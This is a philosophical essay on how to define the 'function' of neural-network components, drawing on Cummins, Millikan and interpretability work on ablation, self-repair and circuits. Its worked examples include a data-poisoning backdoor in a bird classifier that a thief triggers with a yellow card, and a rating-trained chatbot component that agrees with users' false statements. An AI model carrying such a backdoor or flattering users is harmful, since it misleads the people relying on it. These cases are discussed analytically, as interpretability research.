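Cummins argued against the idea that a thing's function explains why it is there. Larry Wright had defended a version of it in 1973. On Wright's view, as Cummins reports it, the heart is there because it pumps blood and not because it makes sounds, so pumping is its function. Cummins objected that this use of "because" needs explaining as much as "function" does.

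Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, explains function in terms of copying. Roughly, a thing has F as a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, partly because of the properties it copied from them, and it exists because they did F. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the example of whiskers, which today's cats have because earlier cats with whiskers reproduced more successfully. A thing can also get a function from whatever produced it, if the producer's own function was to bring about F and it normally does so by making things of that kind. Millikan uses this second condition to cover tools and other artefacts.

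On this account, if randomly scattered molecules came together by accident to form an exact double of you, its heart would not have the function of pumping blood, because it isn't a copy of anything. Millikan accepts this strange consequence and compares the heart to fool's gold, which has enough of the marks of gold to deceive people. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a well-known version of the case, Donald Davidson's "Swampman", and describes how the philosopher Nicholas Shea responds by relaxing the requirement of biological evolution. Theories of this looser kind also allow learning from feedback to give a thing its function, so they might apply to a neural network.

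### Whether gradient descent selects

Several people have said that training is a kind of selection. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) calls gradient descent a selective force, which strengthens weight patterns that reduce error and weakens others. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that the function of a weight configuration depends on its role in minimising the loss during training.

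Millikan's account is stricter than the analogy suggests. In another essay, *Biofunctions*, she explains that the items must belong to a line of copies that survived because a trait went together with a useful effect. Intuitively, the trait must have won out over actual competitors because of that effect. In the philosopher Elliott Sober's terms, there must have been selection for the trait, not merely selection of it.

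A small example shows how far training meets this standard. Let a network's output be af + bg, where f and g are the signals from two neurons, and suppose that the correct answer always equals f. If the signals are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then half the average squared error is

L = ½[(1 − a)² + b²]

Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 adds 0.1(1 − a) to a and subtracts 0.1b from b. If both weights start at 0.5, a is 0.55 and b is 0.45 after one step. After twenty steps, the weight from the useful neuron, a, has grown to about 0.94 and b has shrunk to about 0.06.

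If we delete the neuron that carries g and train the network again, the weight a follows exactly the same path, so the apparent competition between the two connections did not affect a. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if a were slightly larger or smaller, without anyone building those alternative networks. In general, then, the competitors are possible weight values rather than actual ones. Training also fits the idea of copying only loosely, since each step modifies a single network instead of producing offspring.

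Developers select among real competitors when they train several networks, release the best one and let other people copy its weights. But they select whole networks. A useless component can survive in a good network, so the network's success isn't much evidence about the functions of its parts.

Training therefore doesn't clearly meet Millikan's requirements for individual components, but it meets the one that matters most for explaining why a component is there. The weight a is large because of how it affected the loss. Training may meet this requirement better than evolution does. Cummins argued that natural selection can remove a bad genetic plan but can't alter one, so a trait's usefulness has no effect on whether an organism inherits it. Millikan replies that if a trait was selected for, some ancestors survived or reproduced because of it, so it helps explain why their descendants exist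 and have it. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* also argues that a trait's function can explain its presence in evolved systems. Cummins's argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, because a weight's effect on the loss directly determines how the weight changes.

### Deployment functions

Most artefacts get their functions from what people want them for. The ESPP abstract applies this idea to AI. A system has a deployment function to do X if someone designs, deploys or uses it to do X. For example, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that deployment function even if its developers trained it only to predict the next token.

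It is harder to see how the *parts* of a network could get functions in this way. Hurshman (2024), in *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?*, argues that they don't. As the ESPP abstract summarises it, the argument is roughly:

- A part of an artefact has a function that derives from its engineers' intentions only if the engineers have the right beliefs about how that part works.
- The engineers of an opaque neural network have no such beliefs about its components, because the components emerged in training and nobody wrote them by hand.
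- So the components have no functions that derive from the engineers' intentions.

The first premise fits ordinary artefacts well. To explain why a sundial has an upright piece, Cummins says, we give the maker's reason, which was the belief that the piece would cast a shadow and so show the time. Nobody had a comparable reason for putting a particular name-mover head in GPT-2 small.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* rejects the premise, using the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have known this. But they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals helped it survive, so the minerals had the function of forming those structures. Likewise, a network component has the deployment function F if it contributes to the system's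 deployment function by doing F, whether or not anyone knows that the component exists.

This seems right about the minerals, but two things weaken it as a reply to Hurshman. If Roman builders kept using the recipe because the concrete lasted, the minerals may also have had a selected-effect function, so the example doesn't show that purpose alone was enough. And the step from the system to its parts is just Cummins's method, using people's purposes to choose which ability to explain. Hurshman could agree that the minerals contributed to something the Romans intended and still deny that their intentions gave the minerals a function. Whether the minerals were *supposed to* form plates or only did so remains in dispute.

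Researchers can sometimes avoid the dispute by learning what a component does. Olah and colleagues set the weights of a curve detector by hand and knew what each weight was for, so that detector had an intended function even by Hurshman's standard. The trained detector behaved much the same but had no intended function by that standard.

### Five cases

Consider an image classifier that identifies birds in photographs from a camera in a woodland reserve. It has five components of interest.

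**Penguin detector.** The component helped to label penguins in the training photographs. There are no penguins in the wood, so it now has no role there.

**Yellow-card detector.** An egg thief slipped altered photographs into the training data, each showing a yellow card beside a bird and labeled "no bird". The thief can now hide a nest from the camera by hanging up a yellow card. A planted response to a secret trigger like this is called a backdoor.

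The classifier's feather detector is a component that responds to fine feather texture. When the lens is dirty, the detector's activity drops, and so does the classifier's confidence. The staff have noticed this and clean the lens whenever confidence is low. All the training photographs were sharp, so the drop did not affect training.

The developers gave one filter in the first layer random weights and froze it. By chance, the filter responds to edges, and later layers learned to use its output.

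The wing-detecting component works well in daylight, but it can't pick out wings in the infrared photographs the reserve's camera takes at night.

| Component and possible function | Causal-role function? | Selected-effect function? | Deployment function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin detector: detecting penguins | Yes, if we are explaining how the classifier handles penguins | Yes | No, for the reserve's purpose |
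| Yellow-card detector: hiding birds near the card | Yes | Yes | Yes for the thief, no for the reserve |
| Feather detector: showing that the lens is dirty | Yes | No | Yes, once the staff rely on it |
| Random filter: detecting edges | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wing detector: detecting wings at night | No, because it can't | Yes for detecting wings, but it fails at night | Yes on the abstract's view, but it malfunctions |

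The penguin detector keeps its causal-role function even if it never detects a penguin, because Cummins requires only that it *can*. But if we restrict the explanation to photographs from the wood, it no longer involves penguins, and the detector loses this function.

The backdoor example shows that a function can be harmful. Anyone who designs, deploys or uses a system can give it a deployment function, including a thief. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam emails, a component that makes it refuse fails to do its part for the fraudster, although it does what the company wants. Anyone describing a deployment function therefore has to specify whose purpose they mean. If the thief had edited the weights directly instead of altering the training data, gradient descent would not have selected the detector, but the detector might still have a function derived from the thief's purpose under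 Millikan's clause about producers.

The feather detector resembles a case in Cummins's paper. A stone falls from a ruined building and lands upright in a mosaic, and for centuries local people use it to tell the time. Cummins agrees that telling the time is the stone's function, but the stone isn't there because it tells the time. Training kept the feather detector for identifying birds. If the developers later retrained the classifier to give low confidence when the lens was dirty, training could begin to select for the effect that the staff already use.

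The random filter could have a selected-effect function in the looser sense if it weren't frozen. Suppose training could change its weights but left them almost unchanged because any change would have increased the loss. The filter would then have its present weights partly because they were useful. The later weights applied to the filter's output have a selected-effect function in either case, since training adjusted them to use that output.

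### Malfunction

The wing detector raises the hardest problem for causal roles. If a component must be able to do F to have F as its function, it can't have a function it is unable to perform. Millikan says that a defective can opener has the function of opening cans even if it has never opened one and never will. It has that function without *functioning as* a can opener. Similarly, a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood when it can no longer pump. She thinks Cummins explains "functions as" well, but not "function" in the sense that involves purpose. For instance, clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, but a cloud that produces no rain isn't defective.

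Cummins anticipated some of this in a note. He accepts that we can say something's function is to prevent accidents, even though it can't prevent them, if we have the designer's intentions in mind. He sets such cases aside because they play no part in the kind of explanation he is describing.

Suppose the component detects 98 of 100 wings in daylight and 40 of 100 in infrared at night. Someone who accepts only causal-role functions can report both scores, but calling the second a failure requires a standard, and Cummins's definition doesn't provide one. The daylight score can't automatically be the standard, because then every component would malfunction whenever it did better on some other inputs.

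Selected-effect functions do provide a standard. If training kept the component because it detected wings, then detecting wings is its function, and it fails to perform that function at night. Millikan adds that a thing can fail in this way without being abnormal, because it may be in conditions unlike those in which its predecessors succeeded. A component trained in daylight is in such conditions at night.

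Deployment functions also set a standard, which can conflict with the one set by training. Kästner and Crook describe a case involving CLIP, an image model trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers later found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of things and to their written names. Text inside a picture often matches the text beside it, so training plausibly favoured neurons that respond to labels. If so, they were performing their selected-effect function. But if a shop used CLIP to tell apples from phones, the same neurons would cause errors, and on the deployment account something would have malfunctioned.

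The deployment account also has trouble with components that have never worked. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* says that a component has the function F if it contributes to the system's purpose by doing F, and that it malfunctions when it fails to make its *characteristic* contribution. This works for the wing detector, which usually contributes and sometimes fails, though we still have to decide that its characteristic contribution includes working at night. But a component that has never done F has never contributed by doing F, so it doesn't have that function and can't malfunction. Millikan's account can more easily handle a can opener that was broken when it left the factory, because it bases the can opener's function on the things it was modelled on and its makers' purposes.

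For an AI developer, the most important failures will often be deployment failures, because a component can do what training selected it to do and still cause harm. Suppose developers train a chatbot on user ratings, and one component raises those ratings by making the chatbot agree with users. When the chatbot agrees with a false statement, the component is performing the function it was selected for. It malfunctions only relative to a purpose such as giving correct answers.

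### What interpretability researchers mean by "function"

Interpretability experiments mostly measure causal roles. Researchers can ablate a component, patch it, or steer it by pushing its activity in a chosen direction, without knowing why it is there or what anyone wants it to do.

The experiments require the same choices as one of Cummins's explanations. Millikan emphasises that a piece of matter doesn't determine these choices by itself. A washing machine can clean clothes, warm the room and rattle the dishes in the cupboard, and we have to say which of these we are explaining and which inputs and surrounding conditions count. For example, clothes might come out clean because the floor was shaking in the right way, but that isn't usually what we want to explain. For the same reason, a circuit depends on the researcher's choice of behaviour, prompts and ablation.

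Kästner and Crook recommend studying complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, rather than merely as technical artefacts, partly because training gives components roles that programmers don't usually anticipate. But biologists may not use only causal roles. In *Functional analysis and the species design*, Neander (2017) argues that explanations of how bodies and brains work rely on both a minimal notion of function and a notion of normal, proper function, and that neither is Cummins's original notion. She thinks the notion of proper function can contribute significantly to these explanations even if it concerns past selection, which has no relevant causal power of its own in the system today.

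Interpretability researchers also need a notion of normal function when they talk about representation. Williams and colleagues define a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about things outside the system. If a model represents a robin as a sparrow, something in it has gone wrong, but we can't determine what would have been right from a component's causal role alone. Philosophers of representation therefore usually rely on selected effects. On this view, if an activity in the brains of ancestral frogs helped them reproduce by carrying information about flies, the same activity in a frog today represents a fly, even when the frog is looking at a pellet.

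The ESPP abstract argues that deployment functions suit interpretability better because researchers want to predict failures, reduce harmful behaviour and build more useful models, and these aims mostly concern what people use a model for now rather than how it was trained. This is a good reason not to rely on training history when explaining a network's current performance. It is a weaker reason to prefer deployment functions to causal roles, since researchers also look for things in a model that serve nobody's purpose, or only an attacker's. For example, someone searching the bird classifier for backdoors has to be able to find the yellow-card detector before knowing that a thief exists.

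### Are causal roles too cheap?

The main advantage of causal roles is that we can measure them in the network as it is. A researcher who downloads a set of weights can run the model, intervene on its parts and see what each one contributes, even without knowing what data it was trained on or who will use it. An exact copy of the weights will have the same causal-role functions under the same conditions, whatever its history.

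The usual objection is that this account gives functions to too many parts. Cummins himself raised the problem against earlier theories of function. Any effect a part has will contribute to something the system does. For example, the appendix helps to keep people vulnerable to appendicitis. In a network, every neuron with a nonzero output and a nonzero outgoing weight contributes to the exact numbers in the next layer, so almost every neuron might seem to have a function.

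His answer is that such explanations can be true but hardly worth giving. He imagines someone explaining the noise of the circulatory system by saying that each part makes its own sound and that the sounds combine. Everything in the explanation may be correct, but it would be silly to conclude that the heart has the function of making noise. He gives three ways to judge how much an explanation in terms of functions is worth:

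- how much simpler the abilities of the parts are than the ability we are explaining
- how different in kind they are from it
- how much of the work the organisation of the parts does.

The residual stream of a transformer is almost exactly parallel to the noise, since every head and MLP block adds to it. We could say that each component has the function of adding its share, but the parts do the same kind of thing as the whole, and the explanation adds only that the shares sum. The indirect-object circuit suits this kind of explanation much better. Copying a name or noticing a repeated token is simpler than finding an indirect object, and different in kind from it. The heads also have to work together in a particular arrangement, because the S-inhibition heads would achieve nothing without name movers to steer.

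This answer doesn't completely remove the objection. Cummins admits that there is no sharp line between worthwhile and trivial explanations, so it will be doubtful whether some parts have functions. Researchers also still choose which ability to explain, so they could pick an odd one, such as the ability to give the right answer on a particular twelve prompts, and then find components that contribute to it. The usual safeguards against fishing for results help, such as choosing the behaviour and the inputs before starting the search.

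Requiring a history of selection or a human purpose would reduce the number of functions, but it would exclude components that are important to how their networks work. The random filter would have no function under a history requirement, although later layers use it on every photograph. A purpose requirement would also exclude a harmful component that nobody planted or wants.

The working definition should therefore require only a causal-role function, and we should state the ability, inputs and conditions involved. By this definition, the penguin detector and the yellow-card detector are structures as long as the inputs we are considering include penguins and yellow cards. To say that either detector is working badly, we would also have to say what training selected it to do or what somebody wants it to do.

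## When a structure achieves a function

A pattern achieves a function if it helps to bring something about, so we need a way to tell whether it helps. Philosophers of science face a similar problem when they ask which parts belong to a mechanism. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave an influential account of mechanisms in 2000, which Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) summarise in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. On this account, a mechanistic explanation describes the relevant entities, their activities and their organisation in space and time, and shows how these produce the phenomenon. In the indirect-object circuit, the entities are attention heads, their activities include copying names, and their organisation includes the order in which they act.

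Vilas and colleagues complain that many interpretability studies stop once they find a component with a causal effect. They cite research on factual recall in a GPT model, where finding the layers that carried a fact did not mean that editing those layers would change the fact as intended.

Craver later proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism, called mutual manipulability. It requires that

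- changing the part changes the phenomenon, and
- changing the phenomenon changes the part.

For example, damage to a mouse's hippocampus impairs its memory for places, and giving the mouse a maze to learn changes the activity in its hippocampus.

A part can pass the test even if it is spread across several neurons. In the sum-and-difference network, subtracting the neurons' average from each neuron removes the first output and leaves the second unchanged. This shifts the activations along the direction in which both neurons change by equal amounts. Changing the first input moves the activations along the same direction, so the direction passes both halves of the test.

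But the second half excludes very little, since almost any change of prompt changes almost every activation in a language model. It also wrongly excludes weights, which stay fixed whatever the input, and the signal in Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer that carries only token positions. That signal stays fixed too, but the model breaks without it.

A pattern that makes up the whole computation raises a different problem. For example, the recurrent network that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s might have "even" and "odd" states that involve every neuron. Switching the network from "even" to "odd" would then change both the pattern and the phenomenon, so the two halves of the test would be the same intervention and the pattern couldn't fail the test. For spread-out patterns, we need to be more specific about what we are claiming and what would count against it.

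### Five claims about a pattern

Hu and colleagues separate several inferences that researchers often treat as one. They present their principles as questions to revisit in no fixed order, but their distinctions give five claims of increasing strength.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Mistake we could make without it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe reads the variable from activations on new examples | "The model gets the answer right, so it must represent this variable" |
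| The network uses the information | Changing the information changes what later parts compute | "We can read it, so the network reads it" |
| The component is causally relevant | Changing the component changes the behaviour | "Later layers respond to it, so the behaviour depends on it" |
| The component has a particular causal role | Interventions turn out as this account predicts and rival accounts do not | "It matters, so it does what we guessed" |
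| The roles have a particular organisation | Interventions on several parts, or on the paths between them, show which depend on which | "We know what each part does, so we know how they work together" |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. Suppose a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether the chatbot will refuse. This shows only that the layer contains the information. An earlier layer might represent something else, such as the topic, that affects both these activations and the refusal. Even a more accurate probe wouldn't show that the activations cause the refusal. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily track how important the information is to the model's behaviour.

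To find out whether the network uses the information, we could change it and look for changes in later layers. If those layers change, we still have to check whether the chatbot refuses more or less often, because one layer might respond to the change and another might cancel its effect before the output. If refusals change too, then intervening at this layer affects refusal under the conditions we tested. We can't conclude that we have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

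We also don't know what the component does. It might mark a request as harmful, turn that judgement into a refusal, or start an apology, and strengthening it could produce refusals in all three cases. If it marks requests as harmful, strengthening it should also affect the chatbot's answer when we ask whether a request is harmful. If it starts apologies, the chatbot should begin apologising in conversations where there is nothing to refuse. If it only turns a judgement into a refusal, we should see neither effect.

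Hu and colleagues illustrate organisation with an experiment on mice, which had to keep a planned movement in mind during a delay. Activity in a region in each half of the brain predicted the movement. The two sides might have maintained their activity independently, held redundant copies, or depended on each other. When researchers briefly silenced the region in one half, its activity was disrupted but recovered quickly. When they silenced it in both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Either side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown where the recovery came from.

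To show that a structure achieves a function, we need evidence of its causal role. Evidence of causal relevance shows that the structure does something, but not what it does. The working definition does not require organisation, although a full mechanistic explanation does.

### How networks make up for a missing part

Self-repair makes causal relevance harder to measure. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family language model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer when everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let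 later layers respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. It should be at least as large, since later layers may also depend on the missing output. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18 on one prompt, the heads in layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses offset about 70% of the drop in the logit.

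Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small developed backup heads because of dropout during training. Dropout can't be the general explanation, because McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

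For example, suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original effect, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

Part of the repair came from rescaling. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, removing it would leave 9.5 if the divisor stayed the same. If the smaller divisor multiplies everything by 1.02, the logit is 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and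 Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough guide.

Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that normally counteract a head's contribution and do so less when the head is ablated. A few such neurons often accounted for much of the self-repair, but these neurons differed between prompts. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation, and that some of it may be a side effect of ablation.

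### Compensation before anyone ablates

Later research found that parts of a network oppose each other even in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 1 means the same direction. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. Removing a layer would therefore leave the next one with less to undo. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, though, which does have backup heads, so it can't explain every case of self-repair.

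Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in these core neurons by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later unit r to the verdict was roughly a straight line:

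E(λ) = own + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight. If own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5, the unit contributes −0.3 in a normal run and 0.2 at λ = 0. A researcher who compared only these two runs might think the unit's rule had changed to preserve the verdict, but the same rule produces both contributions.

The core neurons could influence 81 units. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between, usually with small errors. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

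This is good evidence that many units respond gradually instead of switching on when something breaks. But a straight line doesn't rule out a backup. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the unit contributes nothing in a normal run and 0.5 at λ = 0, as a backup would. The main experiments also covered only one task, with units chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The claim of a single explanation for self-repair therefore goes further than the evidence.

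The amount of compensation also depends on the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that retrieve the right name in the indirect-object task and accounted for the loss with the equation

H = D − R − B − N

When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the model lost those heads' direct contribution (D), and its preference for the right name fell by H. Other changes in the model restored 0.97 logits. Relief from heads that normally suppress the answer (R) restored 0.32, the net response of all other heads and MLP blocks (B) restored 0.51, and rescaling (N) restored the remaining 0.14.

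In a comparison of six Pythia models at the same direct loss of 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model ended up with a preference about 0.05 above normal, while the 12-billion-parameter model lost about 0.38. Someone who relied on ablation alone would conclude that the heads did nothing useful in the smaller model.

Compensation also occurs when the damaged heads keep working. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in the 410-million-parameter model to 4 bits, using a deliberately crude method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's preference fell by only 0.54.

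### What an ablation can get wrong

Suppose a head P raises a logit by 1, but zeroing P lowers the logit by only 0.3. At least two arrangements of P and another component, Q, could produce this result.

| Arrangement | Run | P adds | Q adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q suppresses P's signal | Intact | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Q suppresses P's signal | P zeroed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q is a backup for P | Intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
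| Q is a backup for P | P zeroed | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If Q is a suppressor, 0.3 is a fair measure of P's net contribution, because P's signal makes Q subtract 0.7. If Q is a backup, P supplies the whole logit in the intact network, and the ablation understates P's contribution by 0.7. We can tell which Q is by looking at what it does in the intact network.

Removing heads one at a time can also miss the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. One of the eight known backup heads, picked at random, had a 0.60 chance of ranking above a random head from the rest, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew once the three main name movers were removed raised that chance to 0.94.

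Some circuits may have no such backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that represent whether something is animate, removed them from four models, and searched again. It found no compact replacement in any of the models. The search could still have missed a backup spread over many edges.

Ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. Suppose that a neuron has a value of 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones, and that the model's preference for "true" is

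2 + (a − 4)

where a is the neuron's value. For a true statement, the preference is 3. If we replace 5 with the halfway value of 4, we remove the neuron's information about which statement it is, and the preference falls to 2. If we set the neuron to 0 instead, the preference falls to −2. The loss is now 5 instead of 1, and the model gives the wrong verdict.

The neuron never has a value near 0 on these statements, and the rest of the network relies on a baseline of about 4. Zeroing removes the baseline as well as the information. Ahmad and colleagues convert any replacement value v into a dose:

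λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the halfway value and Δ is the value for the opposite statement minus the normal value. Here m = 4 and Δ = 3 − 5 = −2, so setting v = 0 gives a dose of −4, four times as far from the midpoint as the value for a false statement. In their experiments, the response levelled off beyond −1, so a real network might not exaggerate the effect this much. Rushing and Nanda recommend keeping interventions close to the network's usual activations, for instance by avoiding zero ablation.

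### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

Researchers often ask whether a part of a network is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, and they can test this by patching in two directions. Noising replaces the part's value in a normal run with its value from a contrasting prompt. Denoising puts the part's normal value into a run on the contrasting prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for studying reward models, associates noising with necessity and denoising with sufficiency.

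The two tests can give different results. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyses circuits in terms of AND, OR and ADDER gates (in an ADDER gate, contributions add up). The table below shows three-part AND and OR gates, and adds a majority gate.

| Parts needed | Noise one part | Denoise one part | Each part is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one (OR) | Still works | Works | Sufficient but not necessary |
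| All three (AND) | Fails | Still fails | Necessary but not sufficient |
| Any two (majority) | Still works | Still fails | Neither |

No single part of an OR gate is necessary, because any other part can produce the output without it. Most search methods rely on noising, so they can't fully recover an OR gate's parts. An AND gate produces its output only when all its parts are active, so no part is enough alone.

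A spread-out structure may behave most like a majority gate. Suppose 100 neurons can carry a signal, and the network answers correctly if at least 60 of them carry it and incorrectly otherwise. Noising any 40 leaves the answer correct, and denoising any 59 in a fully noised run leaves it incorrect. The neurons produce the answer together, but no single neuron is necessary or sufficient, so if we tested them one at a time, we would wrongly conclude that none of them contributed.

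We therefore can't always predict the effect of patching several parts together from the results for single parts. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calls the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects an interaction effect. For two parts of an OR gate, noising either alone causes a loss of 0, but noising both causes a loss of 1, so the interaction is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. For an AND gate, noising either alone causes a loss of 1, and so does noising both, so the interaction is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. According to the paper, nearly every study in mechanistic interpretability uses scores for single components to choose sets of components.

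A part helps achieve a function if changing it makes a difference given some state of the other parts. That state must be one the network reaches on the inputs we are considering, because otherwise almost any neuron would qualify. McGrath and colleagues suggest that theories of actual causation, which deal with what caused a particular outcome, could help researchers decide whether an ablated layer or the layer that replaced it was responsible. Backup heads can meet this condition without any ablation. Rushing and Nanda observed that the backup name movers in GPT-2 small sometimes copy names on ordinary text, so these heads have a name-copying function there even if they contribute little to the indirect-object task.

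### Testing a spread-out pattern

Changing a spread-out pattern as a whole usually makes more sense than removing its parts one by one. Hu and colleagues recommend working out in advance where and when the effects should appear, which later quantities should change and how, and which should stay about the same.

Suppose the same 200 neurons store both whether a sentence's subject is plural and the sentence's tense. We think the network uses the plural pattern to choose the form of the verb. If so, shifting the activations from "singular" to "plural" along that pattern should make "walk" more likely than "walks". The change should appear at the verb, only in layers after the intervention, and should disappear if we block the attention heads that carry information from the subject to the verb. The tense and the choice of verb shouldn't change, so neither "walked" nor "run" should become much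 more likely. An equally large shift in a random direction should have much less effect.

These predictions can distinguish our account from others. For example, if the pattern made plural words more likely in general, the shift would also favour "dogs" over "dog" where no verb comes next.

Wang and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit in a similar way by changing the repeated name and its position separately. The size of an effect can also be informative. For example, the supposed carry signal in Llama could change sums by amounts other than 10.

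Repeating the test on other networks can show which description of a pattern is stable. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, even though different components carried it out. They also cite work on sparse autoencoders in which individual features varied between training runs but the subspaces they occupied recurred. A prediction about neuron 40 may therefore fail in a retrained copy of a network even if the pattern is present. If we can't find the pattern in the copy at any level of description, it may be specific to the first network, but it can still achieve its function there.

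## One structure with several functions, one function in several structures

The working definition allows one structure to have several functions and one function to belong to several structures. Neuroscientists have long argued about both possibilities, because many hoped to label each brain area with its function.

### Labelling brain areas

Psychologists traditionally identified the components of a skill such as reading by studying how people behave, including people with brain damage. But brain imaging showed that tasks that seemed to have no component in common activated many of the same areas, which suggests that an area's function depends on the other areas it interacts with.

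In the mid-2000s, some neuroscientists responded by looking for better labels for brain areas. An area's connections limit what it can do, so it might perform the same few operations in every task. With the right labels, which would have to be more abstract than the old ones, researchers could predict an area's function from its structure and vice versa. Suppose an area is active when people read words aloud, name pictures and reach for a cup. "Recognising words" is too narrow a label for it, but "linking sight to action" covers all three tasks.

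An obvious objection is that such a label is too broad. Linking sight to action could describe much of the brain, and it doesn't let us predict which tasks will involve this area rather than another. In 2012 the philosopher Colin Klein argued for assigning functions to networks of regions instead. On a view like this, the area might help to recognise words when it works with language areas and to guide the hand when it works with motor areas.

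A third option is to give up the ideal of a one-to-one match between structures and functions. A tongue helps with both eating and speaking, and anatomists don't need a single word for the two. Different structures can also do the same job, which biologists call degeneracy. Without a one-to-one match, we can infer less from seeing a part in use. If an area serves three functions, we can't tell from its activity alone which one a person is performing.

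I think an abstract label for part of a neural network can be useful if it names an exact operation. For example, "copies the name it attends to" fits only some attention heads, and we can use it to predict what they will write in any task that directs their attention to a name. We can predict almost nothing from a label like "moves information", which fits every head.

### Parts that serve several tasks

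A part of a network can perform the same operation in several tasks or different operations in different tasks. Induction heads are an example of the first kind, because their matching operation helps both to continue repeated sequences and to find the repeated name in the indirect-object task. A neuron that responds to cars through some inputs and to cats' legs through others looks more like the second.

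Circuits can share many parts and still not be interchangeable. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared circuits for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In entity binding, the model reads something like "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what box D contains. They also searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of the two tasks. Of that circuit's edges, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the binding circuit and 2% to neither.

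Although the two circuits share edges, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on binding and the binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition, where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than running the full model on a contrasting prompt. Counting shared parts is therefore a poor way to find out whether two functions depend on the same structure.

### Are arithmetic and language separate?

Some people with severe damage to their grammar can still do arithmetic, which suggests that the brain handles the two separately. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, looked for a similar separation in five language models: three sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used ten tasks with 500 pairs of prompts each. Some tasks required the answer to a sum such as 2 * 1 + 3, written in numerals or in words. Others presented the same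 sums but asked the model only to spell them out. The purely linguistic tasks were choosing "is" or "are", choosing "he" or "she", and naming the category something belongs to.

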